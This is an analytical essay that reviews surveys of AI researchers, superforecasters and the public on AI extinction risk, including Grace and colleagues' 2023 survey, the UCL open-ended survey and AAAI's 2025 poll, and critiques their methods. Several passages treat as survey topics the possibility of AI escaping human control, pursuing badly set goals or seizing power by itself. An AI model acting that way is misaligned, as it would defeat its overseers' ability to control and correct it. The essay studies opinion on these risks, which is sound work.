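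Price uses an estimated accident rate for commercial aviation as a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk of extinction. There are about 100,000 flights a day, or 36 million a year, and he assumes three serious accidents a year, which gives roughly one per 10 million flights. By contrast, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. The *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned them about the cold.

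One in 10 million is still lenient if we take the principle literally. A plane carrying 100 people with that chance of crashing has an expected loss of 0.00001 lives per flight. An extinction risk with the same expected loss would have a probability of about 1 in 800 trillion. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely, and at that level we would have to take nearly every wild story seriously. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed robber persuades his victim to hand over money by promising a big enough reward. It's also unclear whether Price's figure applies to each new model, each year, or the whole future.

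Price answers that the mugging doesn't matter here because the probabilities people give for AI are "very far from tiny". He cites a 2021 survey of people who already worked on the long-term risks of AI, which is a poor choice, since they are unusually worried. He didn't need that survey, because the lowest median among the conference surveys, 2% in 2019, is 200,000 times his threshold. To bring the probability below it, a sceptic would have to show that ordinary machine-learning researchers are wrong by five orders of magnitude. They could be, because people are bad at estimating small probabilities, but the editors didn't try to show it.

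Price is right that the risk shouldn't be dismissed, but he doesn't show what anyone should do about it, though some of his readers may think he does. Doctors give a patient with mild chest pain an electrocardiogram, but they need more evidence before they operate. Similarly, a small probability of catastrophe easily justifies cheap precautions, such as paying researchers to study the problem or making companies report failures. It takes much more evidence to justify banning a technology that might cure diseases, especially if enforcing the ban gives great power to a few governments or companies.

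The editors' best point was that attention is limited, so ministers who spend their time on doomsday may not get round to biased policing software. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that unknowns multiply so quickly with distance that planning for remote dangers is impractical. But the editors needed evidence that talk of extinction actually crowds out other work. Price accepts that money and time are finite but still prefers a joint approach, since the same regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also wanted people to keep discussing both.

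### Bletchley

Governments took the joint approach, at least on paper. On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They wrote that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintentional, and listed fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and accountability among the issues to address. They didn't use the word "extinction" or say which kind of risk should come first, the question *Nature* and Price had been arguing about. By the 2025 Paris summit, according to Brookings, policymakers had moved away from existential risk.

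## 2022 to 2024: the survey of 2,778 AI authors and its critics

In October 2023, in the weeks before the Bletchley summit, Grace and colleagues emailed about 20,000 people who had recently published AI research and asked what they expected AI to do. They had run smaller versions of the survey in 2016 and in the summer of 2022. A preprint came out in January 2024. According to *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* in Scientific American, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI destroying humanity. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final paper, which covers both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, in October 2025.

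### Who got the survey and who answered it

In 2022 Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. They wrote to a random half of them, because they were sharing the list with another survey, and 738 people (17%) answered. In 2023 they added the ICLR, IJCAI and AAAI conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and tried to contact everyone who had published in any of the six venues in 2022. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of about 21,800 people, and 2,778 of those 18,459 (15%) answered at least one question.

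Grace and colleagues first offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and no payment to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. The median respondent took about 16 minutes. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and people who didn't respond got at least four reminders.

As in 2016, each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. On some topics, including extinction, different people saw different wordings, which lets us see how much the wording affected their answers.

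### Four questions about catastrophe

All respondents got the 2016 survey's question about long-run impact, and each also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first was about the probability that future AI advances will cause this, and the second was about the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause it. The third was the first question with "within the next 100 years" added. The 2022 figures for these questions come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues.

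| Question | People, 2023 | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more | Median and mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: HLMI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% | 5%, 14% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 5%, 15.7% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 10%, 20.5% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | not asked |

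The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave large numbers. On the impact question, one person in ten put at least 25% on an extremely bad outcome. (In one passage Grace and colleagues write that 41% to 51% gave "greater than" 10% on the three extinction questions. They must mean 10% or more. The median answer to the control question was exactly 10%, so no more than half of the group can have gone above it.)

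The answers are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by any route. But respondents asked about losing control gave a median twice as high, and with samples this large the difference in means (19.4% against 16.2%) is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps people find a specific scenario easier to believe than a general one. The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two points, so either respondents think nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

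Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is fair for the medians. The medians, 5% for one wording and 10% for another, varied much less than the answers about dates.

It's less clear what respondents were imagining. Katja Grace, who has led every round, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction and how much for people surviving without power. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and in her experience AI researchers more often express worry about things other than extinction. So "a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" is a slight misquotation, and we don't know what number people would have given for extinction alone.

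In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. A journalist could accurately describe either group as hopeful or afraid.

ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction all came out between the two surveys. Respondents moved their forecast of HLMI 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. But their answers to the two extinction questions that Grace and colleagues had asked before hardly changed, and on the impact question the share who gave an extremely bad outcome 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Thus people came to expect HLMI much sooner without, on average, finding it more dangerous. This is further evidence against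 Etzioni's inference from dates to danger. I would be careful with the fall itself, though

In 2022 only about three-quarters of respondents got as far as the impact question, compared with 97% in 2023. If the least worried people gave up early in 2022, that year's figure was too high.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Its results were "coming soon" when Grace published her replies to critics on 31 October 2025. They still hadn't appeared in March 2026, according to Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction market on what the median would be.

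### Present harms and what to work on

Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each one deserved over the next thirty years. These shares said "substantial" or "extreme":

- AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes: 86%
- AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion: 79%
- AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%
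- Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations: 73%
- AI worsens economic inequality: 71%

Grace and colleagues ranked eleven scenarios by how much they concerned respondents. The one closest to the extinction-risk view, in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, came seventh. The question's thirty-year limit puts this scenario at a disadvantage, because a respondent who expects HLMI in 2060 could rate it as no concern and still be very worried about it in the longer term. But the ranking fits what supporters of the deployment view say, that their colleagues worry mostly about things AI already does or nearly does.

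In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, up from about half in 2016 and 68% in 2022. The survey defined this research as any work aimed mainly at minimising risks, with examples ranging from existential risk to making algorithms easier to interpret. For half of the respondents in 2023, the examples also included work on bias, which made no difference to the result. Someone who fears biased hiring software and someone who fears extinction could both have answered "much more". Newspapers still sometimes cite the result as support for the extinction-risk view.

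Respondents answered more specific questions after reading a summary of Russell's argument that, with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". 41% called this a very important problem, and another 13% called it one of the most important in the field, up from 5% in 2016. 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But as in 2016, most did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

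These answers are consistent if respondents think the problem is important but nobody can do much about it yet. Suppose a researcher thinks alignment matters three times as much as making medical software reliable, but that a year of her work would make only a tenth as much progress on it. She should work on the medical software. This is only one possible explanation, because Grace and colleagues didn't ask for reasons. Some respondents may simply have liked their own field.

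Six months after the pause letter, respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Asked what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 38% chose faster, and 27% chose the current speed. Only 5% chose "much slower", the option closest to what the letter had demanded.

The median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that the argument for Good's intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The median estimate of the probability that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty years. These numbers have barely changed since 2016. Respondents evidently take the argument seriously but expect the explosion to happen more slowly than Good did.

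Two further results help explain why both camps can claim support from the survey. Grace and colleagues found that 55% of respondents thought other people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Sixty-one percent thought users in 2028 would be unlikely to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, which would be a problem for anyone who relies on a doctor or a judge to check those choices.

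### Dietterich's refusal and the wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to answer the survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions require respondents to assume that somebody will build HLMI, which not every researcher accepts, and Dietterich thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funders to pay for a careful analysis.

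His objection to the assumption is good, but it applies only to the impact question. The three extinction questions don't mention HLMI, so a respondent who thinks nobody will ever build it can answer 0%. If the assumption were inflating the results, we would expect those questions to produce lower averages than the impact question, but they produced higher ones.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did answer the survey and regretted it. He complained that respondents had to speculate about extinction without being told how it would happen, and thought that such vague scenarios drew attention away from urgent problems. He is right about the vagueness, but the control question does give a rough mechanism, and its median answer was 10% rather than 5%. A more specific question therefore wouldn't necessarily have produced lower estimates.

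Another worry is that asking about extinction makes it seem plausible. Grace replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw extinction mentioned even as an example. This addresses the order of the questions but not the effect of asking, which no survey on the subject can avoid. She also says that there should be at least one survey about extinction, which seems reasonable because researchers had been telling the public for years that hardly anyone in AI was worried, and the only way to find out was to ask.

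Grace and Dietterich disagree less than it appears. In her replies to critics, Grace writes that the forecasts are rough estimates and that more dedicated analysis would often be a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Dietterich wants the same analysis but thinks the survey distracts from it.

### Who didn't answer

Critics usually complain that 85% of the people invited didn't reply. Grace answers that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey this size, and that a larger one by University College London researchers got 4%. This is true but doesn't show that the 15% who replied were typical of those invited.

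There is mixed evidence on whether interest in the subject drew people into the survey. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. Only 10% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The best evidence comes from people who had thought about the subject little or very little, since they were unlikely to have taken part because of it. Their median on the extinction questions was also 5%, compared with 9% among people who had thought about it a lot.

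(One table in the paper's appendix should be ignored. It shows that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10%, while another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more. Both can't be right, because a group in which 71% answered above 10% has a median above 10%.)

On the impact question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Respondents were about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues reached. If only 48% of the others would have said the same, the share among everyone reached would be just below half, and the true median would be below 5%. A ten-point gap between respondents and nonrespondents is quite possible, so the real median might be 2% or 3%, close to the 2% that Zhang and colleagues found in 2019. But the gap would have to be much larger to make the median negligible.

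Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who had replied to the pause letter, also criticized Grace and colleagues for leaving out the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. She suspected that busy senior people would ignore the survey email, as she had.

Leaving out the ethics conferences makes "AI researchers" a slightly misleading label, but it can't have changed the median by itself. If another 150 people from those conferences had answered and all had said 0%, the share giving at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to 55%, and the median would still be 5%. There is also no reason to expect them all to say 0%, since Michael and colleagues found that women and members of underrepresented minorities, who know a lot about present harm, were *more* likely to think a catastrophe plausible.

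Mitchell was right that senior researchers answered less often. Those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average. But 59% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, about the same share as everybody else. People with 20 or more years in their field were the exception, at 48%.

Some critics objected that the survey was partly funded by Open Philanthropy, which supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then bias the results for a funder. This is a convincing argument that the survey wasn't dishonest. People who care about extinction may still have chosen to ask about it for that reason, but anyone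 can read the questions and judge whether that happened.

### Seventy years between two similar questions

Grace and colleagues point out the most serious problem themselves. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* (HLMI), and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* (full automation of labour). Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

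As in 2016, the two sets of answers contradict each other, this time with a gap of about 70 years. Grace and colleagues offer possible reasons. People were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about a particular surgeon may make automation seem harder. In the preprint they add that people may have estimated when firms would adopt the machines, although they were instructed not to.

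None of these reasons shows which date to believe. A smaller change in the question also produced different dates. Respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI typically put it 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a particular year put it 34 years away. The overall forecast also moved 13 years between one survey and the next, after moving one year in the previous six. Quoting only 2047 as the date when AI researchers expect human-level AI leaves out the 2116 date that the same researchers gave.

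The gap also matters for the question about extinction within 100 years. Its deadline was 2123, which leaves 76 years for something to go wrong after the earlier date but only seven after the later one. Yet the answers were close to those for the question without a deadline, which suggests that respondents weren't basing their risk estimates on their own dates.

Another doubt is that people who say 5% may mean "very unlikely" and would say 0.0001% if they knew how. Grace replies that people who believed that would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to interpret as a tiny number badly expressed. But the college graduates whose estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude had seen other examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were answering in the form "1 in X". They probably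 didn't have one fixed belief that they expressed badly, and may have had no settled number for better wording to recover. Grace is right that the experiment needs repeating, ideally on AI researchers.

### A forecast for 2050 and a proof in 2026

We can now check one of the survey's long-range forecasts against events. Grace and colleagues asked when AI, given a list of famous unsolved mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, would be able to solve one "without more input from humans". The task would count as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year. The averaged forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2050, the latest date for any of the survey's 39 tasks.

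On 20 November 2026, three years after the survey, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the statement and the proof were correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

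Strictly, this doesn't meet the survey's condition, because Alpöge contributed. He directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote in a note that Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes. But if AI fell short of the milestone in 2026 only because a mathematician chose the direction, then 2050 was much too late an estimate.

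A forecast of 50% by 2050 allows some chance of success by 2026, so one early result doesn't prove it wrong. But respondents misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive as well as the timing, and the order is harder to excuse. They expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a problem like this, and to need 22 years before it could routinely prove theorems that leading journals would publish.

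Other groups have sometimes made similar mistakes. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on a benchmark of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from results soon afterwards that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an exercise open to anyone, the combined forecasts for 2025, made only one year ahead, were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

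Some forecasts have also been too early. The 2016 respondents expected AI to reach more milestones by 2022 than it did, so we can't correct the researchers' dates simply by moving them all earlier.

None of this shows whether 5% is too high or too low. Someone who expects HLMI sooner might raise her estimate because there is less time to solve alignment, or lower it because a more capable AI may help to solve it. The check does show that the survey is poor for forecasting but good for its other purpose, finding out what researchers believe. Grace makes this argument herself. People had often said that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey can disprove that even if the researchers' guesses are inaccurate.

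### The same question put to other people

In 2022 a team led by Ezra Karger ran a forecasting tournament on existential risks, with 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 specialists in existential risk in general. Grace and colleagues report the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The table also includes two later polls.

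| Group | Year | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | same | 3% |
| Specialists in existential risk, same tournament | 2022 | same | 4.75% |
| AI authors | 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety | February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
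| 89 people at a Harvard book talk | March 2026 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | between 40% and 60% |

The estimates from the tournament's AI experts and the surveyed AI authors are closer than they look, because the tournament question covered only extinction, while the survey question also included permanent disempowerment. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 3% and of permanent disempowerment at a further 2% would answer 3% in the tournament and 5% in the survey. The tournament's AI experts were also a small group, and the uncertainty in their median runs from about 0.5% to 10%.

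AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 33 and superforecasters put it at 1 in 260, a gap of about eight to one. The superforecasters may have been better at remembering how rarely predicted disasters happen, and the AI experts may have had better reasons to think this one is different. Both groups saw each other's arguments and still ended up far apart. An average person who relies on experts has to choose between these estimates.

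The 59 safety leaders answered a poll before attending a summit on existential security. Nearly everyone at such a meeting already thinks the risk deserves a career, so their median was certain to be high and is weak evidence of what the wider field thinks. Their disagreements are more informative. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Several thought extinction much less likely than disempowerment, and one of them put extinction under 10%. While 73% wanted more effort on the danger that some people will use AI to seize power permanently, the group on average leaned slightly towards less effort on AI that seizes power by itself. The conference authors had also been far more concerned about authoritarian rulers than about AI with badly set goals.

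The Harvard audience came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the

Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from between 40% and 60% to between 60% and 80%. Only eight of them were academics with research or teaching posts, and people who buy tickets to a talk about doom are not a representative sample. Kestin and Soares had also added an instruction to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out regulation and probably raised the answers.

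How people's estimates changed during the evening depended on how much they already knew. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten experts are too few to conclude much from, but the newcomers' reaction is a reason to distrust any poll taken right after people hear one side's best speaker.

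## 2024 to 2026: surveys that asked researchers what worries them

Van Erven had complained that Grace and colleagues made people speculate about extinction. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% wrote about existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers' views are much more "normal", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, than the public debate suggests.

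O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for probabilities, because they think it treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. This is only partly fair. Grace and colleagues published the spread of the answers they received, which is very wide, while someone who answers "misinformation" to an open question doesn't reveal how sure they are or how bad they expect it to be. But an open question has the advantage that nobody can accuse the pollster of suggesting extinction to respondents.

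O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the organisation behind the earlier survey focuses on existential risk. O'Donovan's team also has interests of its own. Their centre studies responsible innovation, and their paper criticises AI safety researchers for putting speculative dangers ahead of immediate ones.

### Who answered

The UCL team had no existing list of AI researchers, so they made one from 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related sections of an online archive where researchers share their work before journals publish it. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment.

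Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed answers from the 4,260 who finished and ticked the consent box, which is 4.3% of those invited. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Grace and colleagues' 15% counted anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the closer comparison, and it is about half as high.

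O'Donovan and colleagues believe that theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Its size keeps random error small, at about half a percentage point either way for the existential-risk figure, but doesn't correct for the missing opinions of 95,000 people. The team expect some self-selection, because people who like answering questions about AI and society are unlikely to be typical of the field.

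The sample also extends beyond people who publish at the big machine-learning conferences to scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. About three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the same share said their job mostly involved AI. The sample could easily include a biologist who uses image recognition to count cells and has no particular reason to have thought about AGI.

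### What people typed into the box

The team received 3,718 replies. Sorting them with software didn't work well, so Ananya Karanam spent a summer reading them. She and her colleagues settled on 51 categories and assigned each reply to up to three. The table shows the four most common categories and some others relevant to the argument.

| Worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, by criminals or others who intend harm | 10.6% |
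| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment, or people losing their agency to machines | 1.0% |

Nearly a quarter of the replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. One person wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and then complained about what people do with much less intelligent systems. Another wrote "Irresponsible deployment of AI to the real-world." This is good evidence for part of the deployment view. Unprompted, AI researchers mostly bring up what people do with AI rather than what AI might do by itself.

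It is less clear which uses the respondents had in mind. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* includes the coder's remark that few people who worried about misuse gave any details. Someone who wrote "misuse" may have meant students using AI to write essays or someone using it to engineer a virus. The team's sample reply for accidental misuse is that AI "can be misused in the wrong hands", which sounds more like a worry about malice. The two largest categories may therefore include some fears of catastrophe, but it is impossible to tell how many.

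### Does 3% mean that researchers aren't worried?

The title of Karanam's article says the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. But she writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment add up to 10.4%. That is a maximum, because one reply can count in several categories. The minimum is 4.0%, the total if everyone in the three smaller categories also mentioned alignment or control. The maximum would rise to 12% if it included "safety", a separate category with 1.6%, where the team's sample reply is about AGI arriving before anyone is ready for it. The minimum could arguably be lower, because the sample reply under "alignment and control" is about people using AI for important decisions without knowing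 whether it serves their interests, and someone could worry about that without thinking of extinction.

Existential risk comes sixteenth in the full list, but the order depends on how finely the coder split the replies. If she had combined the four categories about advanced AI, they could have come second, just behind malicious use. If she had also combined the categories about use, those would have been far ahead, with nearly 25%. The list can't be read as a ranking of worries, because it splits some of them into more categories than others.

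The bigger problem is that every worry gets a low score on this question. Only 4.5% named bias, which hardly shows that AI researchers don't care about it. When the same respondents ticked harms on a ready-made list, their top three were disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. But in the empty box, only 4.0% wrote about privacy and 1.1% about where companies get their training data. People who tick a worry on a list usually don't name it when they have to choose one.

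Misinformation has come up in enough surveys to show how much a survey's format affects its results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and provides one of the figures below, from a question that let each expert choose three of 24 risks. Another comes from AAAI's 2025 survey.

| Respondents | What they could answer | Share who chose misinformation |
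|---|---|---|
| 1,345 AI authors, 2023 | A rating for each of eleven scenarios | 86% (substantial or extreme concern) |
| AAAI members, 2025 | Several ethical challenges | 75% |
| 272 experts on AI risks | Three risks out of 24 | 22% |
| UCL's respondents, 2024 | One worry, in their own words | 9% |

Most of these differences probably come from the survey format, although the groups differ too. Nine in ten researchers could worry about misinformation while nine in ten also have some greater worry. Similarly, the 3.4% who named extinction are those who put it first, and the others may put it second or may never have thought about it.

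### Benefits, and the belief that AGI is inevitable

O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of the UCL respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said that AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Both groups had the same top three likely harms, but the public put worse customer service fourth, while the researchers put less social contact there.

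The 87% includes people who think the benefits and risks are about equal, and who may think both are enormous. It very probably also includes many people who would put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or 10%. Someone who expects AI to cure several cancers and puts the chance of disaster at 5% may reasonably answer that the benefits outweigh the risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI is inevitable, and left respondents to decide what AGI meant. About half (51%) agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. People's answers to this question went with different worries:

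| Worry named | Think AGI is inevitable | Don't think so |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |

Understandably, people who don't expect AGI rarely fear it and are more annoyed by the hype. The difference in concern about privacy is harder to explain. Perhaps people who expect AI to be everywhere also expect it to know everything about them.

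Believers in AGI were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Across the whole sample, four in ten respondents disagreed with that statement and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). So fear of extinction was most common in the group that was keenest on speed. The people who fear extinction and the people who want speed may be different members of that group, since 95% of believers named some other worry. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that researchers who expect AGI want to slow down AI development.

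The survey is also old for this subject. O'Donovan and colleagues published their analysis in March 2026, but respondents answered the survey in June and July 2024. AAAI's panel noted that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic still got fewer than half the answers right on a test of short factual questions. More than two years after the survey closed, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude.

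Progress since the survey has probably persuaded more researchers that AGI is coming, but that alone might not raise the share naming existential risk or alignment much above 3%. If every respondent had thought AGI inevitable and answered like those who did, the share would have been only about 5%. Forecasts of HLMI also moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, but researchers did not become more afraid of it. However, researchers persuaded by something they saw in 2026 may think differently from those who already expected AGI when surveyed in 2024, and finding out would require a new survey.

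### AAAI's members on AGI

AAAI ran its survey for the panel report it published in March 2025. Two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. More than half were in North America.

Members chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on, so each result comes from a different, smaller group. Slightly more than 55% of respondents, or about 260 people, chose reasoning. AAAI doesn't state a number for ethics and safety, but the percentages in that chapter match a group of 160. For example, 55.63%, 58.75% and 49.38% correspond to 89, 94 and 79 people out of 160. So about a third of the respondents answered, and the majority who wanted the ethics and safety communities to coordinate more was 89 people. Two-thirds of the group said the subject was relevant to their own research, so many members who never think about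 it are missing.

The questions about AGI attracted the most attention. O'Donovan and colleagues quote the findings that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that 77% would put "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gives the 76% as a share of all 475 people, but if members could skip this topic like the others, it is a share of a smaller group.

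People who hold the deployment view and people who worry about extinction could both fairly quote the 77% who put building systems with acceptable risks ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which the other 23% preferred. A researcher who thinks AGI is a marketing slogan would choose acceptable risks, and so would one who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Because both would give the same answer, the question can't show how many of the 77% hold each view.

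Doubt about scaling was common in 2025. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 27% of the experts agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. This doubt is mostly about method. A researcher might think that today's approach will stall and that somebody will find a better one in ten years, which would delay the danger without reducing it.

Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, who chaired the AAAI chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best AI systems. He said that "the perception of AI lags about a year or two behind the technology". In the AAAI survey, 79% of respondents said that the public's perception of AI's abilities didn't match reality, and many said hype was steering research. If Kautz is right, at least some of that mismatch comes from people underestimating AI.

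According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% of respondents to the AAAI survey opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, and 82% thought that if private companies develop AGI, it should be under public control. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the proposal as a halt to AGI research until people can fully control such systems, and says most respondents either didn't support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one.

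That addition matters because researchers can oppose a halt for different reasons. Some may think AGI is harmless, while others think it is deadly but expect only the careful laboratories to obey. The 70% opposed a policy, which leaves up to 30% who didn't oppose stopping an entire line of research for the sake of safety. Some of them may have been neutral, but that is still a large share if only 3% of researchers care about the subject.

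The 82% is also surprising, because universities and companies develop most AI without public control, and few AI researchers call for governments to take over image recognition. Members evidently thought AGI would be too important to leave to its owners, though they may have been thinking of monopoly profits and political power rather than extinction. AAAI concluded that researchers favour a "cautious yet forward-moving approach", which is a fair summary of all four results.

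### High risks and high benefits together

O'Donovan and colleagues discuss two other surveys that compared AI specialists with the public. In a study published in 2025, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard asked 2,352 AI scientists how they saw AI's risks and benefits. They contacted corresponding authors on AI papers, and about 8% replied. They then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers.

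| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

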